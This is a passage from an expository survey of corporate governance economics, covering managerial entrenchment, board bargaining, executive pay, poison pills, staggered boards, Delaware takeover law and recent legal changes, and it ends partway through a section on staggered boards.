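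Suppose a manager spends 100,000 dollars of the company's money on himself, and employers respond by offering him 10,000 a year less for the rest of his career. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, this costs a manager with thirty years left about 154,000 dollars, which is more than he took, but it costs a manager with three years left only about 27,000. Chief executives of large companies are often near the end of their careers, so settling up may be weakest for the people with the most power. Jensen and Meckling noticed a similar problem with founders. A founder who expects to sell more shares later has a reason to treat the present shareholders well, but that reason weakens as he gets older, and he cannot guarantee what his successor will do.

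A manager's reputation also matters less if the company cannot easily replace him. Jensen and Meckling argued that agency costs are small if the job needs little special knowledge of the company, the owners can easily judge performance, and finding a replacement costs little. Suppose it would cost the owners 50 to replace a manager who takes 40 more than an equally good replacement would. They are better off keeping him, even if he owns no shares and has no takeover defence. The 40 is an agency rent, which is what an agent gets beyond the pay needed to hire him because his principal cannot fully observe or easily replace him.

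### Boards that approve what managers propose

Takeovers and reputation mostly punish managers after the damage is done. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Fama and Jensen looked at how organisations prevent bad decisions. They divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the result. They called proposing and carrying out "decision management", and approving and checking "decision control". A shopkeeper can safely do all four, because he bears the losses from his own mistakes. Fama and Jensen argued that organisations whose managers do not bear such losses tend to survive only if they give decision management and decision control to different people.

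In a large company, a plant manager might propose a new production line. His superiors review the plan, and the board approves it if it is big enough, so the manager never releases the money for his own proposal. He then builds the line, and accountants who do not report to him measure what it earns. The board also has to approve the chief executive's largest plans, set his pay and dismiss him if necessary.

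Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, notes that Fama and Jensen's joint work extended well beyond companies owned by shareholders. A private university, for example, has no shares, so it has no share price and no raider can buy it. Its trustees have to do much of the work that outside investors do for a company.

Separating the steps achieves nothing if the board approves whatever it receives. Directors need enough information to recognise a bad plan and enough independence to reject it. Fama and Jensen thought outside directors would want to protect their reputations as good judges of business, and could learn a lot from other senior managers on the board. But much of what directors know comes from the chief executive, so they may approve a bad plan in good faith because they have never seen the alternatives.

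### Competition for customers

Jensen and Meckling argued that competition does not stop managers from wasting money if managers at rival companies waste just as much. Many economists have thought that competition would be the main limit on what managers take, because a company that wastes money has higher costs than its rivals and eventually fails. But if every company in an industry needs to spend 80 to make a unit and wastes another 10, they can all charge 90 and survive. Competition would threaten a company that wasted 15, but it would remove the 10 that they all waste only if enough people were rich enough to finance a whole company, run it without outside shareholders and charge 80.

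They also denied that monopoly increases agency costs. The owners of a monopoly gain as much from a dollar of savings as the owners of a competitive company, so they have the same reason to watch their managers. This is a good argument if the owners can act. If they are too scattered to do so, the managers of a monopoly are much freer, because their waste does not threaten the company's survival. Baumol's company, which had no competitors and could earn a profit of 1,600, could waste nearly all of it and stay open. Stulz similarly argues that companies with old assets that bring in a lot of cash can survive for years under poor managers.

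Competition does help shareholders by letting them compare a company's profits with those of its rivals, which gives them some idea of what the company could have earned. Shareholders of a company without close competitors have much less evidence of this.

### Why dispersed ownership survives

Demsetz (1983), in *The Structure of Ownership and the Theory of the Firm*, thought Berle and Means were too generous to owner-run businesses when they judged the large corporation to be worse. Henry Ford in his later years stubbornly insisted on dominating the people around him while his company declined, and his lieutenants could do nothing because he owned it. Demsetz doubted that Ford could have gone on for so long at a company with public shareholders.

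Demsetz also argued that an owner who does not manage will often be stricter about perquisites than one who does. An owner-manager who likes to work only with people of his own religion may accept lower profits to do so. If he stays at home and hires a manager with the same taste, he still loses the profits but no longer gets the pleasure, so he will ask the manager to stop or to accept a large pay cut. Perquisites that shareholders know about are therefore mostly a form of salary. Demsetz called the perquisites they cannot observe "shirking", and he agreed that scattered shareholders find it harder to prevent.

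But dispersed ownership also lets a business raise money more cheaply, because each investor risks less of his fortune. Imagine a business that needs a billion dollars. An investor who had to put most of his fortune into it might want a return of 12 per cent a year to make up for the risk. Thousands of investors who each put in a little might accept 8 per cent, which saves the business 40 million dollars a year. If weaker supervision costs it 15 million a year, the business is still 25 million better off. Demsetz thought companies compete on their form of ownership, so the form that survives in an industry probably suits it. A business that needs little capital and is easy for an owner to supervise will tend to have a single owner.

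He presented this as a mild disagreement with Jensen and Meckling, who had written that delegation lowers a firm's value. The two views are compatible. The founder in the example loses 45 compared with an ideal manager who needs no watching, but may gain much more compared with having no outside money.

Demsetz also doubted that large companies were free of owners' influence. In the ten largest American industrial companies, directors and managers held only 2.1 per cent of the shares on average between 1973 and 1982, but these holdings were worth about 152 million dollars per company. Which figure matters more depends on the decision. If a group with 2.1 per cent spends a dollar of the company's money on carpets, it loses about 2 cents, however rich its members are. If it makes a mistake that cuts the company's value by a tenth, it loses about 15 million dollars. Shareholdings like these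 therefore discourage disastrous strategies much more than they discourage spending on comfortable offices.

The survival of companies with dispersed ownership is good evidence that shareholders are better off with such companies than without them, but it is little evidence of how much their managers take. If dispersed ownership saves a company 40 million dollars a year, the company will survive whether weak supervision costs it 15 million or 39 million. The same limit applies to Jensen and Meckling's observation that the corporation had so far "survived the market test against potential alternatives".

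### Whether managers can loosen the limits

Critics object that these limits are weakest where shareholders need them most. Managers have some influence over each limit. They prepare the accounts investors use to value the shares, often help choose the directors who are supposed to restrain them, and can adopt defences that make a takeover harder.

The usual reply is that investors know managers may loosen the limits, so they pay less for shares in a company that makes this easy. A founder who wants a good price therefore has a reason to choose strong limits and make them hard to change. In the example of the founder's sale, he gets 877.5 for half his company if investors trust the audits and 800 if they do not.

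The reply is strong when buyers can foresee the danger and the manager cannot later alter the terms, but weaker otherwise. Suppose the buyers pay 877.5 and the founder then finds a way to stop the audits. The company saves the 20 it spent on them, but he takes 400 in perquisites and its value falls to 1,600. The buyers lose 77.5 and he gains 22.5, so after the sale he benefits from ending audits that he willingly accepted before it.

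If buyers think there is an even chance of this, they will pay about 839 and break even on average. A low price protects investors from overpaying for a badly supervised company, but the waste continues after they buy it.

The price also disciplines only the seller. A company that regularly needs to issue new shares has to satisfy investors each time, but one that can fund its plans from its earnings may not face them for decades. By then the founder has gone, and the hired managers who run the company never sold the shares or bore the lower price.

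## The view that managers entrench themselves

Owners will put up with a manager who is costly to replace, so managers gain by making themselves costly to replace. Takeover defences are the best-known way to do this, but ordinary business decisions that look nothing like self-protection can have the same effect.

### Investments that suit the incumbent

Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, give the example of a secretary who becomes irreplaceable by using the employer's resources to design a filing system that nobody else can follow. A plant manager does the same by always being in the middle of a project that only he can finish. A chief executive can do it on a much larger scale through manager-specific investment, which means spending the company's money on assets that are worth more under him than under any potential replacement.

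Suppose a company can afford only one of two projects. Project A will be worth 100 under any competent manager. Project B will be worth 90 under the incumbent and 70 under the best replacement. The shareholders would prefer A. But if the manager builds A, the board can replace him at no loss, so he can't demand anything extra. If he builds B, the money is spent and the board can't switch to A. Replacing him would then reduce B's value from 90 to 70, so the board does better to keep him even if he asks for nearly 20 in extra pay, perquisites or freedom. If he and the board split the 20 equally, the shareholders end up with 80 instead of 100, losing 10 because B is worth less than A and another 10 to the manager.

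In this model only the manager's own shares hold him back. Let *α* be the fraction of the company he owns and *s* the fraction of the 20 that he can obtain by bargaining. He prefers B if:

20*s* > *α*(10 + 20*s*)

The left side is the manager's gain and the right side is the loss on his shares. If he can obtain half of the 20, he chooses B unless he owns at least half the company. If he can obtain only a tenth, he chooses B unless he owns at least a sixth. In the second case, a manager with 1 per cent of the shares would waste 10 of the company's money to get 2 for himself. Shleifer and Vishny stressed that the waste can be far larger than the manager's gain, so modest executive pay does not prove that entrenchment costs shareholders little.

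An investment entrenches a manager only if his successor cannot easily undo it. Hiring more workers does little to entrench him, because the next chief executive can dismiss them. A specialised plant that would sell for a fraction of its cost entrenches him much more. He also benefits because directors have trouble judging such projects. Even years later, they may be unable to tell whether the company paid 10 per cent too much for an acquisition.

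The model explains growth differently from Baumol and Marris. If the head of a railroad can earn 5 per cent more than his best replacement from the same assets, his advantage is worth 5 million dollars a year when profits are 100 million. If he lays more track instead of paying dividends, and profits double, his advantage is worth 10 million, even if the shareholders would have done better with the dividends. But he wants growth only in the business he is good at, and he may neglect the company's other businesses. If his skills go out of date, he has a reason to leave the old business. A marketing man whose company now needs a cost-cutter can have it buy another company with well-known brands, which makes him useful again.

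Informal promises can also entrench a manager. A written contract binds the company whoever runs it, but an informal promise may depend on the manager's word alone and lapse when he leaves. So he benefits if employees and suppliers trust him rather than the company. For example, Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making his very profitable films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. Ross was one of the highest-paid chief executives in the country.

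This may explain why a company's share price sometimes jumps when its chief executive dies suddenly, even though the directors were right not to fire him. If they had fired him, he could have taken his business relationships elsewhere, but when he dies, the company probably inherits many of them and no longer has to pay him.

Shleifer and Vishny's evidence in 1989 was indirect. Companies that announced acquisitions often lost market value, especially those with a low Tobin's Q, while companies that sold divisions almost always gained. Their model predicts both results, because a threatened manager will overpay for a business that suits him but has no need to sell one cheaply when better managers are bidding for it. However, managers who simply enjoyed running large companies would also overpay, and Shleifer and Vishny admitted that this simpler explanation would be extremely difficult to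 rule out. They also thought that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for shareholders, which makes the harmful ones hard to identify.

Companies can limit entrenchment with crude rules. Head offices often give each division a fixed budget and require new projects to return more than the cost of capital. These rules block some projects that would entrench managers, but also some good ones. Generous severance pay may also help, because managers who do not fear dismissal have less reason to protect themselves against it.

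### Chief executives who bargain with their boards

A well-informed and independent board could reject project B, but the chief executive usually has some say in who sits on the board. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how directors chosen this way can still be effective monitors in many companies. They modelled the choice of directors as a bargain in which the chief executive's strength depends on how good he seems compared with possible successors.

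In the model, the board revises its opinion of the chief executive after seeing the company's results. If the results are bad, it may dismiss him. If they are good, he negotiates over his salary and who will fill the empty seats on the board. The directors then decide whether to go to the trouble of investigating him further, and a more independent board is more likely to do so. Because he already has the job, an investigation can only put it at risk, so he wants a board that is less likely to investigate.

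In *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) explain why directors give way more readily on independence than on salary. The directors regard the present board as about right, so a small move away from it does them almost no harm, whereas every extra dollar of salary costs them a dollar. Suppose that moving *d* seats away from their ideal costs them *d*², and that each seat is worth 4 to the chief executive. The first seat costs them 1, the second another 3 and the third another 5. They will concede two seats but not the third, which would cost them more than it is worth to him. The two seats cost them 4 and are worth 8 to him, so giving him the same value in salary would cost them twice as much.

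Nobody has cheated the shareholders up to this point. A chief executive with a good record may need less watching, and he might have left without the concession. The danger comes later, if the business changes or his abilities fade while fewer directors are inclined to investigate.

Early tests gave the theory some support. Adams and colleagues cite research that found boards were less independent where the chief executive had served longer or held more shares, though another study found no link with length of service. All these comparisons share a weakness, because companies don't choose their boards at random. A firm that needs directors with inside knowledge may have both a less independent board and a long-serving chief executive, without either causing the other.

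Following the same company over time is a better method. *CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) does this with more than 87,000 annual observations of American companies from 1918 to 2011, covering over 16,000 chief executives. The share of independent directors rose when a new chief executive arrived and then fell during the executive's time in office, and it fell faster after good results, as the theory predicts. But the average fall was only 0.14 percentage points a year. At that rate, replacing one independent director on a board of ten with a dependent one would take about seventy years.

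Graham and colleagues found that a board's past mattered far more. Companies that began with relatively independent boards still had them thirty years later. This changed little when a new chief executive arrived. Companies replaced about a third of their directors then, but with similar people.

These results make it unlikely that chief executives generally fill their boards with subordinates and relatives. They are weaker evidence about friends, because the study counted a director as independent if he had never been an officer of the company and did not share the chief executive's surname.

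After 2002 the main American stock exchanges required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Boards then stopped becoming less independent as chief executives stayed longer. Instead, chief executives became more likely to also become board chairman as they gained seniority. They may have been seeking another way to get the freedom that the new rules had taken away, but the study's data are not enough to establish why this happened.

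Graham and colleagues also studied share returns when chief executives died in office. Returns were about 3 per cent higher if the executive had been powerful, meaning that he had served for a long time, chaired the board or founded the company. This fits poorly with the bargaining theory, in which a chief executive becomes powerful because he is unusually good, and Graham and colleagues think it fits entrenchment better. It does not show that the boards should have dismissed these executives because, as Shleifer and Vishny argued, an executive who is fired may take valuable relationships with him.

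### Whether powerful managers set their own pay

Economists usually treat executive pay as a remedy for the conflict between managers and shareholders. The board designs a contract that rewards the chief executive for doing what the shareholders want. Bebchuk and Fried (2003) presented the managerial-power account of pay in *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem*. They argued that pay is also part of the conflict, because the directors who negotiate it have reasons to please the chief executive.

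Directors at the 200 largest American companies earned an average of 152,626 dollars in 2001, and a seat also brought prestige and useful contacts. To keep the seat, a director needed a place on the company's list of candidates, which the chief executive could influence. If a director who owns 0.01 per cent of the shares stops the company from paying its chief executive an extra 5 million dollars, his shares gain 500 dollars, but he may lose a seat that pays him three hundred times as much every year. A reputation for haggling would not help him get seats elsewhere either.

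Bebchuk and Fried thought that the main limit on executive pay was outrage. A pay package that looks indefensible embarrasses the directors and may turn shareholders against them. Thomas and Martin, whose work they cite, found that chief executives' annual pay fell by an average of 2.7 million dollars over the two years after shareholders put forward resolutions criticising it. Such resolutions are rarely binding, so the fall suggests that publicity works. The risk of outrage also gives managers a reason to take their money in forms that outsiders overlook, such as retirement benefits and company loans. Bebchuk and Fried called this camouflage and argued that it can cost shareholders more than the excess pay, because payments designed to escape notice usually reward performance poorly.

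If managers use their power over the board to raise their own pay, those with more power should earn more. Studies have found that chief executives who also chaired the board earned 20 to 40 per cent more. When the largest outside shareholder's stake was twice as large, pay other than salary was 12 to 14 per cent lower. In companies without an outside shareholder holding at least 5 per cent, executives were paid more for profits that came from luck, such as a change in the oil price. Another study followed 129 companies that adopted takeover defences. Their chief executives already earned more than the market rate, and the excess grew afterwards, even though executives should accept lower pay for a safer job.

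The correlations are consistent, but most have more than one explanation. A board may both appoint its chief executive as chairman and pay him more because he is exceptionally able. The result on takeover defences is harder to explain in other ways, since it comes from comparing pay at the same companies before and after.

Other economists explain high pay by competition for talent. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), assume that a better manager raises the value of any company by the same percentage, and so is worth more to a bigger one. Suppose two companies, worth 100 billion and 10 billion dollars, are choosing between two managers, one of whom would add 0.1 per cent more to the value of either company. The better manager is worth an extra 100 million to the large company and 10 million to the small one. The large company hires him, but it has to pay him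 at least 10 million more than the other manager earns, or the small company would hire him. If both companies become six times as valuable, that difference rises to 60 million without any change in the managers' ability or the boards' strength.

Between 1980 and 2003 the market value of large American companies rose sixfold, and so did their chief executives' pay. Gabaix and Landier found that, in their model, the growth in company size could explain the whole increase in pay. The model also produces large differences in pay from tiny differences in ability. If the best chief executive replaced the 250th best, the company's value would rise by only 0.016 per cent, but the best is paid over 500 per cent more. The Wall Street Journal calculated that 0.016 per cent of General Electric's value, then 362 billion dollars, was nearly 58 million dollars.

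Later data fit as well. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat report in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that average firm value fell by 17 per cent and CEO pay by 28 per cent between 2007 and 2009. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19 per cent and pay by 22 per cent.

But the managerial-power account also predicts that pay will rise with the stock market. Bebchuk and Fried argued that the boom of the 1990s gave boards an excuse for large increases and made shareholders less inclined to object. That pay follows firm value therefore doesn't show which account is right. *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?*, an article in the *Review of Finance*, compares industries by how easily a chief executive's skills transfer between companies. Pay for luck was more common where skills transfer easily, which suggests that competition has something to do with a practice that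 Bebchuk and Fried blamed on power. Yet the article reports no evidence that differences in the talent pool explain the overall rise in pay.

Gabaix and Landier probably have the better explanation of why average pay rose so much. They found it implausible that the average chief executive was stealing about 80 per cent of his pay, as a literal version of the opposing view would imply. Bebchuk and Fried better explain why some chief executives earn more than others at companies of the same size. Gabaix told the Wall Street Journal that bad governance raises pay by about 10 per cent on average.

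The two explanations can also work together. If a few badly governed companies overpay, well-governed ones have to match them or lose their managers. Gabaix and Landier showed that this effect could raise all managers' pay by a large amount, so even pay negotiated honestly at one company may reflect managerial power at others.

### How a poison pill works

Managers can also protect themselves openly. In 1868 the railroad baron Cornelius Vanderbilt was quietly buying up shares of the Erie Railroad. When the men in control noticed, they issued many new shares for him to buy, and he lost more than a million dollars and failed to get the company. *Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (Cain, McKeon and Davidoff Solomon, 2014) retells this story but calls it apocryphal. The poison pill also uses new shares to stop a bidder, but in a more orderly way.

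Under a poison pill, the board gives every shareholder a right to buy new shares at a low price. They can use this right only if someone acquires more than a set fraction of the company, often 10 to 20 per cent, without the board's consent. That buyer's rights then become void. The board can cancel all the rights for a trivial sum before anyone crosses the threshold.

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 10 dollars each, and a bidder triggers the poison pill by buying his fifteenth share. The holders of the other 85 shares each buy one new share for 5 dollars.

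| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 100 | 185 |
| Value of the company | $1,000 | $1,425 |
| Value of a share | $10.00 | $7.70 |
| Bidder's fraction of the company | 15% | 8.1% |
| Value of the bidder's shares | $150.00 | $115.54 |

The bidder has lost 34.46 dollars, about 23 per cent of his money, to the other shareholders. They paid 5 dollars for each new share, which is worth 7.70, while each of their old shares fell by 2.30. The company has lost nothing, because it received 425 dollars for the new shares. Actual pills often let each holder buy several new shares, which makes the bidder's loss much larger. Bidders therefore almost always stop below the limit and try to get the board to cancel the pill.

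### Why a staggered board makes the pill last

A bidder who cannot persuade the directors can try to replace them. He may keep his holding just below the level that triggers the pill, nominate his own candidates at the annual meeting, and promise shareholders a good price once those candidates have cancelled the pill. If all the directors stand for election every year, he can win control of the board in one election.

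If the company has a staggered board, a bidder needs two annual meetings to win control of it. With nine directors in three classes, he can win three seats at the first meeting and three more a year later. Shareholders usually cannot speed this up by dismissing the other directors or adding seats to the board. During that year, the six remaining directors can keep the poison pill in place, and the bidder has to hold his financing together while the company's price changes and his own board perhaps loses patience. Without the pill, he could buy a majority of the shares before the second meeting, and the old directors would be unlikely to resist the new owner for long.

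Most American public companies had staggered boards when Bebchuk and Fried wrote in 2003. Most of the largest have since given them up, often under pressure from institutional investors. Unlike a staggered board, a poison pill needs no shareholder approval, and a board can adopt one overnight, so a company without a pill today is not much easier to buy than a company with one.

Cain and colleagues counted completed hostile takeovers of American companies from 1965 to 2013. Hostile deals fell from 40 per cent of all takeovers in 1967 to about 5 per cent in 2013. Even in the peak year of 1973, only about one company in 200 was taken over by a hostile bidder, and since 1995 the figure has never been much above one in a thousand.

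Surprisingly, successful hostile takeovers became more likely after courts and legislatures had approved the poison pill. Cain and colleagues suggest that with clear rules, bidders knew which obstacles they had to overcome. Another possible explanation is that lawmakers dealt with pills mainly when hostile bids were already common. The count also includes any deal that the target resisted for a while, so a pill that only made the bidder pay more would not show up as a deterrent. There is a separate dispute over whether pills help shareholders by raising the price or hurt them by deterring bids.

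### The limits set by Delaware's courts

Three Delaware decisions set most of the limits on how a board may resist a takeover. In *Moran v. Household International* (1985), the state's Supreme Court held that directors could adopt a poison pill without a shareholder vote, even before any bidder had appeared. They would have to justify keeping it if someone made a bid.

*Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985) set the test for directors who resist a takeover. The oil company Unocal fought off a bidder by offering to buy back shares at a high price from every shareholder except the bidder. The court allowed this, but said directors who resist a bid must show reasonable grounds for seeing a threat to the company and must respond in proportion to it. This is stricter than the usual deference to directors' business judgement, because directors facing a takeover may be thinking of their own jobs.

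The test proved easier for boards to pass than many bidders had hoped. In 2010 Air Products tried to buy Airgas, a rival supplier of industrial gases, which had a staggered board and a pill. Air Products eventually offered 70 dollars a share. It won three board seats at that year's annual meeting, but the new directors looked at Airgas's plans and agreed with their colleagues that the price was too low. In *Air Products v. Airgas* (2011), the Delaware Court of Chancery let the pill stand. The judge thought that the shareholders already had all the information they needed to judge the offer, but that precedent allowed the board to decide for them. Air Products gave up, and in 2015 Airgas agreed to sell itself to Air Liquide for 143 dollars a share.

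### Changes to shareholders' power in 2025 and 2026

Recent legal changes have mostly concerned lawsuits and shareholder proposals rather than takeovers. In March 2025, after Tesla and some other companies had moved their legal homes out of Delaware, the state made it harder to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Most such deals are now safe from challenge if either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes of disinterested shareholders approves them. Courts previously required both approvals, and a controlling shareholder still needs both to buy out all the others. The same law introduced Delaware's current definition of a controlling shareholder.

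These parts of the law mainly help dominant owners. Hired managers gain more from another part, which limits the documents shareholders can demand. Shareholders can generally see formal records such as minutes and board papers, but not the emails that might reveal the directors' real reasons for approving something.

In May 2025 Texas went further and let its listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3 per cent of the shares before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. Tesla, by then a Texas company, adopted the 3 per cent threshold almost at once. A stake that size was then worth more than 30 billion dollars, so the rule excludes nearly everybody except Elon Musk and the largest fund managers.

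The federal regulator, the SEC, has made it riskier for those fund managers to press for change. An investor with more than 5 per cent of a company can file a short disclosure form if it does not seek to influence control. In February 2025 the SEC's staff advised that an investor may lose the right to use this form if it makes its vote for directors depend on the company doing what it recommends, such as dropping a poison pill or a staggered board. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they studied the advice. They can still vote against directors, but companies often remove a defence without a vote when investors threaten to oppose their directors.

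In November 2025 the SEC's staff also stopped ruling on most companies' requests to leave shareholder proposals off the proxy card, leaving companies to rely largely on their own judgement for the coming season. In September 2026 the commission proposed going much further by abolishing Rule 14a-8, which lets a person who has held 2,000 dollars' worth of shares for three years submit a proposal. A second Texas law of 2025 lets qualifying companies require a proposer to hold either a million dollars' worth of voting shares or 3 per cent of them, and to canvass the holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. If the federal rule is abolished, a small shareholder who wants a vote on such a company's staggered board would have to increase their holding to one of those thresholds and pay for the canvass.

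## The view that protection from removal can serve the owners

Daines, Li and Wang note in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (2017) that many companies already have a staggered board when they first sell shares to the public. This is odd if staggered boards only help managers, because founders would then get less for their shares. Perhaps founders value their jobs more than the money, or buyers don't read charters closely. Another explanation, held by some economists and lawyers, is that shareholders can gain when managers and directors are hard to remove.

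### Takeover threats and short-term results

Jeremy Stein argued in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (1988) that the fear of a takeover can make even a loyal manager focus on short-term results. The manager knows more about the company's prospects than its shareholders do. If profits fall for a while because he is investing, shareholders may think the business is in trouble, and a raider can then buy it for less than it is worth.

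Suppose a company is worth 100 and has a project that would raise its value to 105 but reduce profits for two years. Shareholders cannot judge the project, so when profits fall they value the company at only 80. A raider who knows better offers 90, and they gladly accept. If the chance of such a bid is *p*, the project leaves the shareholders with an average of:

105(1 − *p*) + 90*p* = 105 − 15*p*

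This is more than 100 only if *p* is less than one third. If a bid is more likely than that, a manager who cares only about the shareholders will reject a project that would have made the company more valuable. A manager who also fears for his job will reject it at a lower probability of a bid. With a staggered board and a poison pill, he could invest and resist a bid until the results appeared.

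The size of the problem depends on who understands the project. If two raiders understood it, they would bid the price up towards 105 and the shareholders would lose nothing. If the manager could convince shareholders that the project was good, the price would not fall.

Managers of failing companies will also ask for patience, and shareholders who cannot recognise a good project cannot tell which managers deserve it. Amihud, Schmid and Solomon report in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* that Lucian Bebchuk, the best-known critic of staggered boards, has argued that even if investors are short-sighted, protecting boards is not necessarily good for shareholders in the long run. Protection saves some good projects but also keeps some bad managers in their jobs, and Stein's argument does not establish which effect is larger.

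### Promises to suppliers, customers and workers

Shareholders may also gain if a takeover defence reassures the people the company does business with. Suppose a supplier can spend 100 on a machine that is useful only for making one company's parts. The company informally promises to pay a total of 120 for the parts. Once the machine is built, a new owner could break the promise and offer 70, and the supplier would have to accept. The supplier will therefore build the machine only if it thinks the chance of a broken promise is below 40 per cent.

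Breaking the promise is worth 50 to the new owner, who can pass some of that to the shareholders as a takeover premium. So a bid can enrich both the bidder and the shareholders without improving the business. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers made this argument about hostile takeovers in 1988. But if suppliers expect such bids, they will not build the machines, and the shareholders will lose the benefit of the parts.

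On this view, a takeover defence is a bond that makes the company's promises more believable. William Johnson, Jonathan Karpoff and Sangho Yi found some support for this among newly listed companies, which had more defences when they had important business relationships to protect. However, a staggered board keeps out new owners who might break promises but doesn't stop the present managers from breaking them. It also gives managers time to build the personal trust that, as Shleifer and Vishny argued, makes them expensive to replace.

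### The board as arbiter and as final authority

In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout went further, arguing that a board should not work for the shareholders alone, because other groups also put something into the company that they cannot easily take out.

An inventor, an investor and a manager might each put 60 into a business, in money or in work that is useless elsewhere, and together produce 300. If they fix their shares in advance, each has a reason to slack, because he gets his share anyway. If they leave the division until later, they will fight over it. If each spends 50 on the fight, each ends up with 50, less than he put in. They would do better to pay an outsider 30 to divide the money. If he divides the rest equally, each gets 90.

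Blair and Stout thought the board of a public company was such an outsider. Directors can act as arbiters because they do not keep what they refuse to others. One objection is that only shareholders elect directors, so the board may favor them. Blair and Stout replied that shareholders' votes have very little effect in large companies. On their theory, the proxy system that alarmed Means is useful because it prevents shareholders from taking everything.

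Supporters of this view find it harder to explain why directors would divide the money fairly. A board that answers to several groups can defend almost any decision by citing the interests of one of them. For example, it can say it is keeping an unprofitable plant open to protect the workers, when the directors may just find closing it unpleasant.

Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor, also wants a powerful board, but he thinks it should use its power to make shareholders richer. He draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out that if one person reviews every decision another makes, the reviewer really has the authority. Thousands of shareholders with different aims and little information cannot run a company well, so Bainbridge thinks they are better off leaving the final say to directors. Making directors more accountable to shareholders would give shareholders back some of that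 authority.

Bainbridge's argument is a good one against letting shareholders vote on ordinary business decisions, but a weaker one for staggered boards, because shareholders who can replace the whole board once a year judge its record rather than each decision. His argument applies to the annual vote only if directors start making decisions to please shareholders, and then the case for protecting directors from removal depends on whether shareholders are as badly informed as Stein assumed.

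### Leniency in exchange for information

The arguments so far are about protecting the board from shareholders. Shareholders may also want the board to be lenient with the chief executive, because she will not ask for advice if asking can lead to her removal. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model this arrangement and ask how it changes when the chief executive can get advice from an AI system instead.

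In their model, a chief executive works to find a possible deal and then has to assess it. Her ability and the deal's difficulty are both random numbers between 0 and 1 that nobody can observe. Without help, she assesses the deal correctly only if her ability is at least as high as the difficulty, so she fails half the time. She can ask the board for help, but the board then learns that the problem was too hard for her. A chief executive who needs help has an expected ability of 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the average candidate, so a board that acted on this information would often want to replace her.

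A chief executive who expects the board to remove her over problems she reports will keep quiet about them, and the company will lose the benefit of the board's advice. Shareholders therefore do better to choose a somewhat friendly board. Such a board will sometimes keep a bad chief executive even when a better replacement is available, but it will hear about problems in time.

An AI system upsets this bargain because the chief executive can consult it privately and at almost no cost. Suppose it can solve the easier half of all problems. The problems she cannot solve alone are harder than average, so it solves only a quarter of them, but she no longer needs the board for that quarter. To keep her asking about the rest, shareholders have to make the board even friendlier. She becomes harder to dismiss, and they can pay her less because her job is safer. In the model, the lower pay cancels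 out her gain from the greater security, and the company loses value.

The result is better for shareholders if AI mainly improves the chief executive's judgement. She is then more productive and needs less pay to make an effort. But lower pay also gives her less reason to be open with the board, so the board still has to become friendlier. Directors can use AI too, but this reverses the effect only if it helps them considerably more than it helps her. Writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Ferreira thinks this is unlikely because most independent directors work part-time, while chief executives use AI daily.

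Ferreira and Li offer a theory but do not test it. Much depends on their assumption that the chief executive's use of AI is private. If directors could read her exchanges with the system, she would find it harder to hide the problems she could not solve, and the board might learn more about her than before. The basic bargain does not depend on AI, though, and it gives a reason why well-informed shareholders may sometimes choose the friendly boards that look like entrenchment.

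### Two indices of takeover defences

If protection mostly serves the owners, protected companies should be worth more than similar unprotected ones. In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick scored about 1,500 large American companies by counting how many of 24 provisions favouring managers over shareholders each one had. Companies with higher scores had a lower Tobin's Q and lower returns. A dollar invested in September 1990 in the companies with the lowest scores grew to 7.07 dollars by the end of 1999, while a dollar in those with the highest scores grew to 3.39. After allowing for differences in risk and investment style, the gap was 8.5 per cent a year.

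The gap in returns was the more surprising result, because investors who know that a company wastes money pay less for its shares and so should still earn a normal return. The gap suggests that investors were still finding out which companies wasted money. Suppose they value two companies at 100 each, then gradually learn over ten years that one is worth twice as much as the other. The better company's shares will return about 7 percentage points more a year during those years and no more afterwards, although the difference in value remains.

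Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Charles Wang reported in 2013 that the gap in returns had disappeared after 1999, while companies with more points still had lower values and weaker operating results. They concluded that investors had learned to tell companies with more points from those with fewer. But technology shares soared in the 1990s, so some of the original gap may have reflected which industries the companies were in.

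The index's data also contained errors. Jens Frankenreiter, Cathy Hwang, Yaron Nili and Eric Talley compared the index with companies' actual charters in *Cleaning Corporate Governance* (2021) and found an error rate of more than 80 per cent. The index adds up 24 entries, so if each entry had a 7 per cent chance of being wrong, about 82 per cent of companies would have at least one error. Correcting the errors substantially weakened the link between the index and returns.

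Many of the 24 provisions also have little practical effect. Some obstruct a bidder only until he replaces the board. In 2009 Bebchuk, Cohen and Allen Ferrell reduced the list to six: staggered boards, poison pills, golden parachutes (large payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover), limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws, and requirements for more than a simple majority to approve mergers or amend the charter. Companies with more of these six had lower values and, between 1990 and 2003, lower returns. The other 18 provisions had no such association.

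Yet five of the six, even the poison pill, are weak defences on their own. A golden parachute, for example, makes a takeover only a little more expensive. Amihud and colleagues were therefore puzzled to find that each of these five was associated with a Tobin's Q about 2 per cent lower, even after allowing for staggered boards. They explain the provisions as a symptom of bad management, since managers who run a company badly may also adopt every protection they can get.

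### Comparing companies with and without staggered boards

Most research on whether protection helps shareholders has concentrated on staggered boards, because they have a substantial effect. One estimate is that, after a hostile bid, a staggered board raises a company's chance of still being independent a year later from 31 to 64 per cent.

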